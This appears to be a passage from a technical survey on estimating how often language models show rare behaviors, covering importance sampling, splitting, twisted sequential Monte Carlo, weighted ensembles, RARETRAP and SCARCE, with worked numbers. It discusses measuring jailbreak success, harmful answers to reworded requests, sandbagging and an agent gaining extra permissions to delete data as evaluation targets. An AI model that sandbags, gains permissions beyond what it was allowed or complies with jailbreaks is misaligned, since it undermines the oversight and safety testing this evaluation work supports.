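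The overlap between two methods also gives a rough estimate of how many types of trigger both missed. Ecologists estimate animal populations the same way. Suppose one search finds 30 types, another finds 20, and 10 are in both sets. The first search found 10 of the second's 20 types, or half. If it also found about half of all types, there are about 60 in total. Together the searches found 40, so about 20 remain. This estimates the number of missed types, not their share of the posterior, and it will be too low if both searches favor the same easy-to-find triggers.

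A tester can also check coverage by collecting known triggers from user reports, incident logs or earlier searches, hiding them from the sampler, and counting how many it finds. If the sampler's probabilities are available, the tester can also compute how likely it was to write each known trigger. A very low probability for an input that people often type reveals a gap in coverage, even if the sampler's own hits look excellent. Known triggers are probably easier to find than unknown ones, so a good result may overstate coverage. Known triggers are also useful starting points for new searches.

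Tests with known answers also help interpret a search that finds nothing. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, compares how likely a search is to fail when a model has a problem and when it doesn't. Suppose a search finds a hidden behavior 58% of the time when it is present and never raises a false alarm. If a tester initially puts the chance that the behavior is present at 50%, a failed search should lower it to about 30%. If the search succeeds only 22% of the time, as on AuditBench's hardest models, a failure should lower it only to about 44%. Kaur adds that a search that succeeds equally often on safe and unsafe models provides no evidence either way.

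These calculations apply only to the kinds of input the search could have reached. Testers should therefore report which languages, prompt lengths, numbers of turns and tools they left out, along with the rule for grouping hits and any known triggers the sampler missed. "No hits in 100,000 English prompts of up to 100 tokens, with no follow-up messages" is more useful than "no hits in 100,000 prompts", because the next tester can see which kinds of input are still untested.

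## Estimating the probability by reweighting hits

A successful search can also provide an estimate of p(behavior), the overall chance of the behavior. The sampler's hit rate overestimates this chance, because a good sampler produces hits far more often than ordinary use does. *Importance sampling* corrects the overestimate by weighting each hit. If the sampler produces an input a thousand times as often as users do, a hit on that input counts as a thousandth of a hit.

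### The weight and the ideal sampler

Multiplying and dividing by the sampler's probability q(x) leaves the formula for p(behavior) unchanged:

p(behavior) = Σ p(x) × p(behavior | x) = Σ q(x) × [p(x) / q(x)] × p(behavior | x)

The last expression is an average over inputs drawn from q. A tester can estimate it by drawing n inputs from q, running the target model on each and computing

(1/n) × Σ w(x) × h, where w(x) = p(x) / q(x)

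The sum runs over the n draws, and h is 1 for a hit and 0 otherwise. Suppose a sampler for the worked example produces B half the time. B makes up 1% of real inputs, so its weight is 0.01/0.5 = 0.02. In 10,000 draws, B comes up about 5,000 times and yields about five hits. These hits add 5 × 0.02 / 10,000 = 10⁻⁵ to the estimate, which matches B's true contribution to p(behavior).

The estimate is unbiased, meaning its average over many repetitions is correct, as long as q gives nonzero probability to every input that can lead to the behavior. How much the estimate varies between repetitions depends on the sampler.

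The ideal sampler is the posterior over whole transcripts given the behavior. Every draw from it is a hit with a weight of p(behavior), so a single draw would give the exact answer. Nobody can use this sampler directly, because computing its probabilities requires knowing p(behavior). But the closer a sampler is to it, the less the estimate varies.

The posterior over prompts alone is much less useful. If a sampler draws prompts from p(x | behavior) and the target model then responds as usual, the estimate is exactly as noisy as plain sampling. The noise depends on the average of (w × h)², which is

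Σ p(x)² × p(behavior | x) / q(x)

This sum equals p(behavior) whether q is the input distribution or the posterior over prompts. In the worked example, the trouble comes from A, which makes up 9% of the posterior and almost never produces a hit. When it does, the hit has a weight of 11.5, a million times the true probability. Even the best possible sampler of prompts, which draws each one in proportion to p(x) times the square root of its behavior rate, needs about 15% as many draws as plain sampling.

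To do better, the sampler has to control the response as well as the prompt, unless the tester can compute p(behavior | x) exactly. In that case, the tester can replace h with this probability, and the posterior over prompts becomes ideal again. The exact computation is possible when the behavior is an exact string or when the model always picks its most likely token.

Any search method can become an estimator if the tester can compute the probability of each input it generates. A trained investigator qualifies, since its token probabilities are known. A Markov chain samples from a tilted distribution with an unknown constant Z, but Z is the average of exp(s(x)/T) over ordinary inputs, which the tester can estimate separately. An optimizer such as GCG doesn't qualify, because a great many sequences of replacements could end at the same prompt and nobody can add up their probabilities. One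 way around this is to train a sampler on the optimizer's hits, freeze it and estimate from fresh draws. (PRBO averages the logarithm of a similar ratio, so it gives only a lower bound.)

### A precise answer that is 23 times too low

Suppose a search has found only C, the odd string that triggers the behavior half the time, and the sampler produces only C. About 500 of 1,000 draws are hits, each with a weight of 10⁻⁶. The estimate is 5 × 10⁻⁷, with a standard error of 3% of that value, but the true probability is 1.15 × 10⁻⁵, which is 23 times higher.

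The estimate accurately measures how often C causes the behavior, but C accounts for only 4% of occurrences. The tester could not tell this from the data, because the hit rate is high, the weights are all equal, and a second run would give nearly the same answer.

This sampler breaks the condition for an unbiased estimate because it never writes A or B. The usual fix is to draw a small share of inputs, say 1%, from the input distribution itself. Every input then has some probability, no weight can exceed 100, and the estimate is unbiased. But in 1,000 draws, the chance of at least one hit on A or B is about one in 9,000, so the tester will almost certainly report 5 × 10⁻⁷ again. If such a hit does occur, its weight of 100 raises the estimate to 0.1, about 8,700 times too high. These errors cancel only over many thousands of repetitions, so they remain a problem for someone who runs the test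 once.

### How many draws are enough

Two things make an estimate noisy: too few hits, and uneven weights among the hits. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* separates them:

(relative standard error)² = (1/n) × [(1 − r)/r + χ²/r]

Here r is the sampler's hit rate, and χ² is the variance of the hits' weights divided by the square of their average. With a hit rate of 10% and equal weights (χ² = 0), 900 draws give a 10% error. If χ² is 9, the same error takes 9,900 draws.

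Testers usually monitor the weights through the *effective sample size*, the number of equally weighted hits that would be about as informative:

(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

If 99 of 100 hits have a weight of 1 and the last has a weight of 99, the effective sample size is about 4. *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (2016) proposes a version based on KL divergence, which is less sensitive to a single large weight and gives about 20 for the same hits. A low value by either measure is a clear warning that the estimate may be unreliable, but a high value is only weak evidence that it is sound, since the sampler that writes only C gets a perfect score.

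Forward KL, which does register missing regions, determines roughly how many draws a sampler needs. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, show that in fairly general conditions the number is about

exp(KL(posterior ‖ q))

and that this many draws are both necessary and sufficient. The divergence here compares the posterior with everything the sampler writes, including non-hits. It equals the forward KL of the hits plus log(1/r), so the formula can also be written as exp(KL(p_S ‖ q_S)) / r.

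The exponential makes differences in KL enormous. An accurate estimate takes about 20 hits from a sampler with a forward KL of 3, and about 70 billion from one with a forward KL of 25. Both values occur in the tests that Xun and colleagues ran on the "get sandbagged" question. Applying the formula to their samplers gives:

| Sampler | Forward KL of its hits | Hit rate | Draws needed |
|---|---|---|---|
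| Plain sampling | 0 | 0.0056% | 18,000 |
| Fine-tuned on true hits | 3.1 | 18% | 120 |
| System prompt chosen by estimated reverse KL | 25.1 | 28% | 3 × 10¹¹ |

The system prompt produces hits 5,000 times as often as plain sampling, but an estimate based on it would take about 16 million times as many draws. The real number could be larger, because Xun and colleagues capped the KL. The fine-tuned sampler needs very few draws, but building it took about 3.7 million inferences. Plain sampling with the same number of inferences would yield about 200 hits, enough for an estimate with a 7% error.

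With too few draws, the estimate usually comes out too low. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (2026) restates a bound on the chance of avoiding this. If a tester uses 1/400 of the draws the formula requires, the chance that the estimate is close to or above the true value is at most about 5%, plus a term that is small when the logarithms of the weights cluster around their average.

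The formula gives an order of magnitude for the number of draws, and the error guarantee improves slowly above that threshold. In *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026), the error bound falls as the fourth root of the number of draws, so guaranteeing a 10% error could take 10,000 times the threshold. Actual errors can shrink much faster, and plain sampling reaches 10% at 100 times the threshold. *Beyond exponential tilting* also notes that the variance of the weights can be infinite when the KL is finite, because the logarithm dampens rare, huge weights. A tester who looks only at the variance might give up on a sampler that would work.

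For a real behavior, though, a tester with enough true posterior samples to compute the forward KL could simply count them to estimate p(behavior).

### Wu and Hilton's experiment

Wu and Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), made low-probability estimation a research problem for language models in a paper presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025. The task was to estimate how often a random prompt makes a model pick a particular token. The models were transformers with one, two and four layers that always picked their most likely next token. ARC's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* describes this setting as a simple one built for comparing methods.

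Wu and Hilton used eight input distributions, including hexadecimal characters, Python code and Spanish words, each of which drew the tokens of a prompt independently. To measure the true probabilities, they ran 2³² (about 4.3 billion) random prompts and used the same prompts for every target token. These measurements are rough for the rarest targets, because a token with a probability of 10⁻⁹ appears only about four times in 2³² prompts, giving a relative error of about 50%. They selected target tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵ and gave each estimation method a budget of 2¹⁶ (65,536) samples. With that budget, plain sampling would find fewer than one hit on average even for the most common targets.

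Two of the four methods used importance sampling. One was MHIS, the Markov chain that replaces a token at a time. The other, Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS), uses a separate table of token probabilities for each position in the prompt:

qᵢ(v) ∝ pᵢ(v) × exp(gᵢ(v) / T)

MHIS uses the same formula to propose a replacement token, with pᵢ(v) as the token's ordinary probability and gᵢ(v) as its predicted effect on the target token's logit. ITGIS improves its tables as it goes:

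1. It draws a batch of prompts from the current tables.
2. At each prompt, it uses the gradient to predict the effect of every possible token at every position.
3. It adds these predictions to a running average and rebuilds the tables.
4. It weights each hit by p(x) / q(x), using the tables that produced that prompt.

Suppose a token normally appears 1% of the time at some position and raises the logit by 3, the other tokens have no effect, and T is 1. The token's probability in the new table is 17%, so we multiply the weight of each prompt with that token there by 0.01/0.17, or about 0.06.

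These tables would reproduce the tilted distribution q* exactly if every token added its own fixed amount to the logit, but they can't represent combinations of tokens. If both "New York" and "Los Angeles" trigger the behavior, the tables raise the probability of all four words, so they also produce "New Angeles" and "Los York". MHIS samples from the tilted distribution itself, so it can keep the right words together.

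The other two methods, Quadratic Logit Decomposition and Gaussian Logit Difference, extrapolate from the model's internal activations without needing a hit. Both importance-sampling methods beat them overall, and all four beat plain sampling. ITGIS tended to do better on the smaller models and MHIS on the larger ones. Wu and Hilton attribute this to larger models behaving less linearly and being more likely to respond to combinations of tokens. Quadratic Logit Decomposition was slightly better on average than Gaussian Logit Difference.

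In later work in the same setting, Parulekar and Liu report that importance sampling over prompts often finds no hits for the rarest targets and returns an estimate of zero. Wu and Hilton's error measure is infinite for a zero estimate, so they adjusted each method's estimates with a fitted curve before ranking the methods. Parulekar and Liu object that fitting the curve requires the true probabilities, which a tester wouldn't have. A method that often returns zero therefore looks better in the ranking than it would in practice.

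*Optimizing Importance Sampling Methods for Rare Output Estimation in LLMs* tries to make MHIS more efficient through *delayed acceptance*, a technique that generally uses a quick approximation to reject poor proposals before computing the full acceptance ratio. The move from single tokens to whole responses was a bigger change. Angell and colleagues chose to work with whole responses, which *predicting rare llm failures with 30 fewer rollouts* considers closer to real safety evaluations.

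### Altered copies of the target model

Angell and colleagues estimate the elicitation probability of one query at a time, under ordinary sampling of the response. To do this, they draw responses from an altered copy of the target model, shifting its internal activations by an adjustable amount during generation so that it refuses less often. A stronger shift produces harmful responses more often, but the responses are less like the original model's, which makes the weights uneven.

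Two adjustments, which Xun and colleagues later combined in their composition method, keep the copy close to the original. *Mixing* averages the copy's next-token probabilities with the original's, giving the original a share α. This limits the weights because the original's probability for any token is at most 1/α times the mixture's. *Switching* uses the original model to finish the response, so the probabilities cancel after the switch and the weight depends only on the opening. With α at 0.5 and a switch after five tokens, no weight can exceed 2⁵, or 32. Without the switch, the limit for a 50-token response would be about 10¹⁵. Switching suits refusals because the first few words of a response often determine whether the model complies.

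The best settings for strength, mixing and switching would minimize the forward KL from the posterior, but finding them requires posterior samples. Angell and colleagues approximate them with the *cross-entropy method*. They generate responses from copies of the model with random settings and keep the harmful ones. They weight each harmful response by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the mixture of random copies. Then they choose the settings that give these responses the highest weighted average log-probability. Scoring a new combination of settings takes one pass over each saved response and no new sampling. If none of the random copies produces a certain kind of harmful response, that kind can't influence which settings are chosen.

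They tested five safety-trained models on the same 313 harmful requests as before. They chose one sampler for each model using 10% of the requests, then drew 1,000 responses to each request and compared the estimates with those from 10,000 plain samples. Most estimates agreed closely. Importance sampling matched plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. It could estimate rates of around 10⁻⁴ from 500 samples, where plain sampling would have a 5% chance of getting at least one hit.

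The method also worked for flattering the user and inventing facts, two faults that arise on harmless but leading questions. It was at least as accurate as plain sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was greater for flattery, the rarer fault.

The lowest of these estimates are unchecked. A behavior with a probability of 10⁻⁴ appears once in 10,000 samples on average and has a 37% chance of not appearing at all. Angell and colleagues left requests with no harmful plain samples out of the comparison, but they still report estimates as low as 5.0 × 10⁻¹², for Phi-4's response to a request for ways to make someone feel inferior because of their gender. That estimate may be right, but a sampler with poor coverage usually gives an estimate that is too low, and the altered copy may rarely produce the kind of harmful answer that the original model would give.

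### Rewordings and unseen queries

Estimates that take less compute made it practical to compare many wordings of one request. Angell and colleagues had Grok-3 write 25 ordinary paraphrases of each of 309 requests, without trying to trick the target model. Rewording often changed the estimated rate by several orders of magnitude. For Llama-3.1-8B, the estimate was 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ when the request was for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, and 0.28 for the most harmful paraphrase, which asked for the leading method to encourage xenophobic stances.

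Picking the highest of 25 noisy estimates tends to exaggerate the change, but plain sampling confirmed the pattern. For 100 of the requests, Angell and colleagues drew 100 responses to the original and 100 to its most harmful paraphrase. Llama gave at least one harmful response to 11% of the originals and 61% of the paraphrases, and Phi-4 did so for 5% and 31%. The rate for one wording therefore does not reliably predict the rate for the topic, so an estimate of p(behavior) has to average over many wordings. A few wordings may account for most of that average, since the worst can be a million times riskier than the others.

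Angell and colleagues then used the estimates to forecast the risk on new queries. If F(τ) is the share of queries whose elicitation probability is τ or lower, the chance that at least one of n new queries exceeds τ is

1 − F(τ)ⁿ

For example, if one query in a thousand exceeds τ, the chance that at least one of a thousand new queries will exceed it is 63%. Angell and colleagues randomly split the 7,725 paraphrases, used 30% to estimate F, and found that the forecasts were reliable for the other 70%. This test is easier than it sounds because, with 25 paraphrases of each request, a random split almost always puts some in both groups. The "unseen" queries are therefore mostly new wordings of requests that the forecast already covers. The forecast also applies only to queries like those in the sample, so it would not account for a new topic with a much higher rate.

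The method requires access to the model's weights. Angell and colleagues tested it only on single-turn queries to models without a separate reasoning stage. A long chain of reasoning would add many more factors to each sample's weight unless the switch came early.

### Iterative unalignment

Angell and colleagues need some hits to choose their sampler. If a behavior has a probability of 10⁻⁸ and the altered copies don't already produce it, there may be nothing to learn from. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, from September 2026, trains a sampler without requiring any hits. The sampler is again a copy of the target model, but training changes its weights:

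1. The copy generates 128 responses.
2. A *surrogate*, a smooth score related to the behavior, measures how close the copy is to producing it. If the behavior is using a certain word, the surrogate is the log-probability of that word, averaged over every position in the response.
3. A penalty measures how far the copy's next-token probabilities have moved from the original model's.
4. Training adjusts the copy to raise the surrogate minus λ times the penalty.
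5. If the weights become too uneven, λ increases. Otherwise it decreases.

This continues for 300 rounds, or 38,400 responses. Until a tenth of the responses are hits, λ depends on the effective sample size of all the responses, and after that it depends on the effective sample size of the hits alone. After the last round, the researchers freeze the copy and estimate the probability from fresh draws.

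The penalty is a reverse KL divergence, which puts little weight on missed regions even though they can ruin an estimate. The researchers found that measures that emphasize missed regions are unreliable in training because a batch rarely contains the responses that would reveal the problem. The penalty makes the copy less likely to concentrate on a few responses, but it can't restore a form of the behavior that the surrogate neglects.

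Plain sampling is too slow to check estimates near 10⁻⁹, so the researchers chose behaviors whose probability they could find another way. Most of their tests asked whether a chosen token appears anywhere in a response of 10, 30 or 50 tokens. At each position, the model's probabilities give the exact chance that the token comes next. Adding up these chances until the token first appears gives an unbiased estimate of the behavior's probability from every response, even though the token almost never appears. About a million responses were enough to determine a probability of 4.0 × 10⁻⁹ to within 0.74%.

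The tests covered 319 behaviors in two small models, GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2, with 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters. The researchers counted how many draws each method needs for 95% of its estimates to fall within a factor of ten of the truth. These are results for GPT-2 Small:

| Behavior | Probability | Plain draws | Reweighted draws | Saving in compute, including training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
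| One rare token in 50 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 92 million | 1,103 | 949 times |
| "The", "was", "connect" in order, in 10 tokens | 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.4 million | 1,152 | 35 times |
| The same words in any order | 3.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 805,000 | 4,096 | 11 times |
| "The", "was", "and" in any order | 6.6 × 10⁻³ | 455 | 256 | 0.007 times |

The top row gives averages over ten tokens. The saving is greatest for the rarest behaviors and smaller when the behavior can occur in several orders. In the bottom row, training the sampler takes far more compute than it saves. Even 128 draws gave useful estimates for 60 single-token behaviors with probabilities from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁷. On average across these behaviors, 95% of the estimates fell within a factor of 15 of the true probability.

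Changing the weights worked better than adding a fixed shift to the model's activations or to its output logits. For 10-token responses, the method took about four times as many draws on Gemma-2 as on GPT-2 Small, possibly because Gemma-2's vocabulary is five times as large.

The researchers also compared the trained samplers with the Markov chains of Dorman and colleagues, giving the chains 38% more compute and the same surrogate as a guide. For a token with a probability of 6.2 × 10⁻⁴, both methods were accurate to within a few percent. At 1.1 × 10⁻⁵, both estimates were about 35% too low. For three rarer tokens, the chains found no hits and returned zero, while the trained samplers' estimates were within 40% of the true values. However, the researchers used the same schedule of biases for every token, and tuning it might have improved the chains' results.

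All these tests had a surrogate that closely matched the behavior. When the researchers used a sampler trained to produce "connect" to estimate the probability of related behaviors, such as producing "connect" or one of several other words, the error grew with the mismatch. For a more serious behavior, like an agent gaining extra permissions and deleting data, they suggest a surrogate that rewards a necessary step, such as issuing a delete command. The surrogate can safely include harmless cases, because the judge gives those a weight of zero. Leaving out harmful cases is much worse, because the sampler may rarely produce them. For example, if the agent could also destroy the data by overwriting it, a sampler trained on delete commands might almost never overwrite data, and the estimate would probably be too low.

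Each behavior also requires a new training run, which took between 3.5 and 18 minutes on one graphics processor for GPT-2 Small and 45 minutes for Gemma-2. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) generate text only with the original model, so they don't need to build a separate sampler. They regularly shift sampling toward unfinished responses that seem more likely to end in the behavior.

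## Estimating the probability in stages

*Splitting* turns one tiny probability into a product of larger ones. It needs a severity score that rises from ordinary behavior toward the target behavior. If the target behavior is writing at least 20,000 tokens, the score could be the length of the response. If one response in a hundred exceeds 1,000 tokens, and one in a hundred of those reaches 20,000, the probability of reaching 20,000 is 0.01 × 0.01, or 10⁻⁴. For rising thresholds L₁ to Lₘ, where Lₘ is the score that counts as the behavior,

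p(behavior) = P(score ≥ L₁) × P(score ≥ L₂ | score ≥ L₁) × … × P(score ≥ Lₘ | score ≥ Lₘ₋₁)

A modest number of runs is enough to estimate each factor, provided the tester can get runs that have already passed the previous threshold. Splitting makes them out of earlier runs:

1. Draw N inputs from the input distribution, run the target model on each, and score the results.
2. Set the threshold at the score that the top tenth reach, and discard the rest.
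3. Copy the survivors until there are N runs again.
4. Vary each copy with Metropolis–Hastings moves, rejecting any move that takes its score below the threshold.
5. Return to step 2, and stop when the threshold reaches the score that counts as the behavior.
6. Multiply the pass rates. For the last stage, use the share of runs that show the behavior.

According to *SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026), engineers have used one version, *subset simulation*, for over two decades to estimate how likely structures are to fail.

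Suppose the behavior has a probability of 10⁻⁵, and splitting reaches it in five stages, each with a pass rate of 0.1 and 1,000 runs. If the runs in a stage are independent, the squared relative error of its pass rate is (1 − 0.1) / (0.1 × 1,000), or 0.009. Over five independent stages this adds up to 0.045, so the relative error of the product is √0.045, about 21%. Plain sampling would need about 2.2 million runs for the same precision, compared with 5,000 here. The advantage grows as the behavior gets rarer. At 10⁻¹⁰, ten such stages use 10,000 runs in total and give an error of 30%, while plain sampling would need about 110 billion runs to match that.

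These errors are best cases, because the runs in a stage aren't independent. The 1,000 runs in the second stage descend from 100 survivors, and a copy that has barely changed from its parent adds little information. If each of the four later stages is equivalent to only 250 independent runs, the error rises from 21% to 39%. Extra moves make the copies more independent, but every move requires another run of the target model and the judge. With ten moves per copy, the total is 41,000 runs, about 50 times fewer than plain sampling. Wang and colleagues suggest about 20,000 runs per stage for a 10% error at 10⁻⁵. Independent runs would need only 4,500 per stage, so the larger figure allows for correlation between copies.

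The last stage also gives an approximate sample from the posterior, but its hits may all descend from a few of the original inputs, so they can be more alike than true posterior samples.

### How a misleading score loses a route

Suppose two kinds of prompt make a model write 20,000 tokens or more, with a total probability of 5 × 10⁻⁵. Requests for long lists account for 10⁻⁵. The more items a user asks for, the longer the response gets, so the score rises gradually. The other 4 × 10⁻⁵ comes from questions that normally get a one-word answer but send the model into an endless loop when worded slightly differently.

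Suppose 50 of the first 1,000 inputs are questions with one-word answers, each a small edit away from a question that makes the model loop. The first threshold, perhaps 500 tokens, discards all 50 because their answers are too short. The later copies are variations on requests for lists. To turn one of them into a looping question, the chain would have to pass through questions with one-word answers, which the threshold rules out. The estimate is therefore about 10⁻⁵, a fifth of the true value, and a second run will probably give a similar result.

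There is a 4% chance that the first 1,000 inputs include a looping question. If they do, that question gets the top score, and its copies fill the top tenth by the third stage. The procedure then ends with an estimate of 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 10⁻³, which is 20 times too high. Over many repetitions the estimates average to the correct probability, even though almost none of them is individually correct.

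Splitting therefore works well only if the score rises along every route to the behavior. A tester can check a known route by making small changes to a hit from another search and scoring the results. If the changed inputs score no higher than ordinary inputs, splitting would probably discard that route.

### Learning which partial responses are promising

With language models, it is natural to split responses while the model is still writing them. The ideal score for a partial response is the probability that it will end in the behavior if the model continues as usual. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, trained *twist* functions to approximate this probability. Their method extends many partial responses side by side, one token at a time, and gives each the weight

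ψ(text so far) / ψ(text before the latest token)

where ψ is the twist. It then redraws the set in proportion to these weights, which copies promising responses and drops most of the others. At the last token, the judge's label replaces the twist. The estimate of p(behavior) is the average weight at each step, multiplied over all the steps.

Suppose 1% of responses to a request begin with "Sure" and the rest with "Sorry". A response that begins with "Sure" becomes harmful with probability 0.1, and one that begins with "Sorry" does so with probability 10⁻⁵. A thousand plain responses would contain about one harmful answer on average. With perfect twists, about ten of the thousand responses begin with "Sure" before the first redraw and about 990 do after it. Later redraws keep favoring the texts that are likely to become harmful, so nearly all of the finished responses are harmful. But the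 estimate still depends on how many responses began with "Sure" before the first redraw, which typically varies by about a third. Zhao and colleagues can reduce this error by also using the twists to choose the next token, so that "Sure" comes up more often before any redrawing.

The estimate is unbiased for any choice of twists because the last step uses the true label. But poor twists make it noisy, and good ones are hard to learn when the behavior is rare. *Improving Constrained Language Generation via Self-Distilled Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* points out that the training signal is sparse and uninformative if the original model seldom produces the desired outputs. It addresses this by repeatedly refining the model so that such outputs become more likely. Another option is to start with a milder version of the behavior, which is common enough to learn from, and raise the threshold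 in steps. *Adaptive multilevel twisted sequential Monte Carlo for rare events estimation in language models* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, August 2026) combines twists with levels.

### Weighted ensembles

The weighted ensemble method of Liu and colleagues requires no training. It gives each of N partial responses a weight of 1/N and has the original model extend them. At regular checkpoints, it sorts the responses into bins, gives every occupied bin about the same number of responses, and divides each bin's total weight equally among its responses.

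For example, 98 of 100 partial responses might fall into an ordinary bin and two into a promising one. After the redistribution, each bin has 50 responses. Each ordinary response has a weight of 0.98/50 = 0.0196, and each promising one has a weight of 0.02/50 = 0.0004. If five of the promising responses end in the behavior and none of the ordinary ones do, the estimated probability of the behavior is 5 × 0.0004 = 0.002.

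Each bin keeps its total weight, so the estimate is unbiased however the method sorts the responses. But the sorting largely determines how much the estimate varies. Liu and colleagues tested several versions on a small story-writing model, where a toxic ending to one opening had a probability of about 1.24 × 10⁻⁵. Each estimate used 14,336 samples, and they repeated each method 40 times. Efficiency in this table is the number of plain samples that one of the method's samples is worth:

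| Method | Hit rate | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Bins based on activations, then on toxicity | 76.7% | 2.16 |
| Bins based on toxicity only | 97.3% | 0.38 |
| Random bins | 0.1% | 0.18 |
| Twisted sequential Monte Carlo | 44.7% | 0.47 |
| Altered model, as in Angell and colleagues | 45.0% | 0.63 |

(The last two efficiencies come from applying the same formula to the spread of those methods' estimates.)

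Sorting by toxicity alone gave the highest hit rate but was less efficient than plain sampling. The toxicity classifier rates the text written so far, and the first words of a story that will turn toxic may look harmless. The model's internal activations can reveal more about how the story will continue. The best version therefore sorted responses by activations up to the eighth checkpoint and by toxicity score after that.

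Even this version only doubled the efficiency of plain sampling, and its estimates had a standard deviation of 1.6 times the true probability. The reference value is also rough because it comes from about a million plain samples, which would contain only about 13 hits, so its error is close to 28%. Differences of a few percent between the methods' average estimates therefore mean little.

On harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, the average weighted-ensemble estimate was closer to the reference than the averages from the two competing methods. But for requests about disinformation and about hate, the estimates varied at least as much as estimates from plain sampling would with the same 1,024 responses. For requests about illegal goods, where harmful answers were rarest (0.25%), they varied less than half as much as plain-sampling estimates would.

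Weighted ensemble has a clearer advantage when a tester revises the rubric. Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity cutoff after sampling, which raised the reference probability for another story opening from 4.4 × 10⁻⁵ to 2.9 × 10⁻⁴. Rescoring the saved responses gave an estimate of 2.85 × 10⁻⁴ for one of the weighted-ensemble versions that started with activations, but only 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ for twisted sequential Monte Carlo, because that sampler had concentrated on the original, narrower behavior.

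### RARETRAP and prompts made from random numbers

Weighted ensembles and twists estimate the probability for one prompt at a time. RARETRAP, a method from Eshra and colleagues, estimates it over a distribution of prompts, and the tester needs only the ability to send prompts and read the responses.

Splitting needs small changes that keep a prompt similar to its parent, but such changes are hard to make in text. RARETRAP therefore makes each prompt from 200 random numbers drawn from a normal distribution. A fixed formula turns these numbers into 40 points in the space where a small *surrogate* model represents its tokens, and the token nearest each point goes into the prompt. The splitting procedure changes the numbers slightly, generates the new prompt, and keeps the change if the target's response still passes the threshold. Each new stage combines 100 survivors with 900 new evaluations.

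Eshra and colleagues used RARETRAP to estimate the probability of responses of at least 20,000 tokens and of extreme repetition. The method first tries 200 prompts, and if at least 20 are hits, it reports the hit rate and stops without splitting. This happened in 16 of 40 tests on open-weight models, and their claim that RARETRAP can work with as few as 200 evaluations rests on such cases. The runs that used splitting took between 1,900 and 3,700 evaluations.

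For GPT-5.4, the estimated probability of reaching 20,000 tokens was 1.3%, from 1,900 evaluations. Plain sampling with the same number of evaluations would have found about 25 hits, for an error of 20%, so splitting offered little improvement. Splitting was more useful for Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, where the estimate was 3.4 × 10⁻⁴ from 3,700 evaluations and plain sampling would have found about one hit.

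With length as the score, every run in these tests reached the behavior, but length doesn't always rise gradually. For Nemotron Nano 9B, the thresholds were 637, 1,267 and 20,000 tokens, and 93% of the responses in the last stage reached 20,000. Most responses that got past 1,267 tokens apparently never stopped. RARETRAP would tend to miss prompts that lead to such loops if all their close variants get short answers, as in the example of the one-word questions.

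Eshra and colleagues compared RARETRAP with plain sampling in four of their settings. In each, the average estimate from five RARETRAP runs fell within the 95% interval from plain sampling. They claim accuracy only for the range of probabilities that these comparisons cover. They also warn that ties can bias the estimates, which matters here because every response that hits the length limit gets the same score.

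The probabilities apply to the constructed prompts, which are strings of 40 tokens chosen without regard to grammar or meaning. A different surrogate produces different strings and can change the estimate drastically. Qwen3.8-27B fell into extreme repetition on 5.0% of prompts made with one surrogate and 0.09% of those made with another. The provider's safety filter blocked 73% of the initial prompts to Claude Sonnet 4.6, but about 30% by the fourth stage, because the splitting had favored prompts that got through.

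Eshra and colleagues therefore describe the results as controlled reference measures, not estimates of how common the behaviors are in deployment. A developer can use them to compare models on the same prompts. With one surrogate, the probability of reaching 20,000 tokens ranged from 0.13% for Nemotron-3.5-Lightning to 100% for Phi-4-reasoning, which exceeded the limit on all 200 prompts.

### SCARCE and scores learned from failures

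Length is easy to measure, but there is no obvious way to measure how close a polite refusal is to a harmful answer. Wang and colleagues' SCARCE learns a score from labeled examples. A neural network converts each case into a vector, and the score measures how close that vector is to the vectors of known failures.

They first tested this on a classifier of handwritten digits, estimating how often random changes to an image altered the classifier's answer. The average true probability was 0.40%. The best learned scores also gave 0.40%, while traditional subset simulation gave 0.96%.

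For language models, the vectors came from the internal activations of the judge, Llama-Guard-3-8B. The score couldn't separate jailbreaks from other responses cleanly, so Wang and colleagues estimated how often it exceeded a cutoff and then corrected the result:

p(jailbreak) = p(flagged) × precision / recall

Precision is the share of flagged responses that are real jailbreaks, and recall is the share of real jailbreaks that the score flags. If the score flags one response in 10,000, with a precision of 90% and a recall of 25%, the estimated probability of a jailbreak is 10⁻⁴ × 0.9 / 0.25 = 3.6 × 10⁻⁴. The best cutoff was the 75th percentile of known failures' scores. It flagged only about a quarter of those failures, and dividing by recall accounted for the rest.

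The average error was 2.6%, but the reference probabilities had an uncertainty of 27.9%, so the true accuracy is unknown. The test was also easier than the small probabilities make it seem, because the attacks succeeded 5% to 25% of the time. Wang and colleagues got the small probabilities by assuming that only a small fraction of users were attackers, as few as one in a thousand, and multiplying the success rate by that fraction. A tester could get the same answer by measuring the success rate with plain sampling and doing the multiplication. The experiment doesn't show whether the method can measure a jailbreak that rarely works even for attackers.

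A learned score rises only toward failures that resemble the labeled ones. When Wang and colleagues switched to a different style of attack, the old correction gave an error of about 42%. Fitting a new correction to labeled examples of the new attack reduced the error to 2.9%. The choice of score didn't transfer well either, since one of the best scores for digits had an average error of 56.6% on jailbreaks.

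Wherever the tester stops, SCARCE's estimate is, with 95% confidence, at most 20 times the probability of the event that the stages lead to. This guarantee requires that no stage overestimates its pass rate on average, and it doesn't cover underestimates, such as those caused by a missed route.

### GA-AMLS and splitting in activation space

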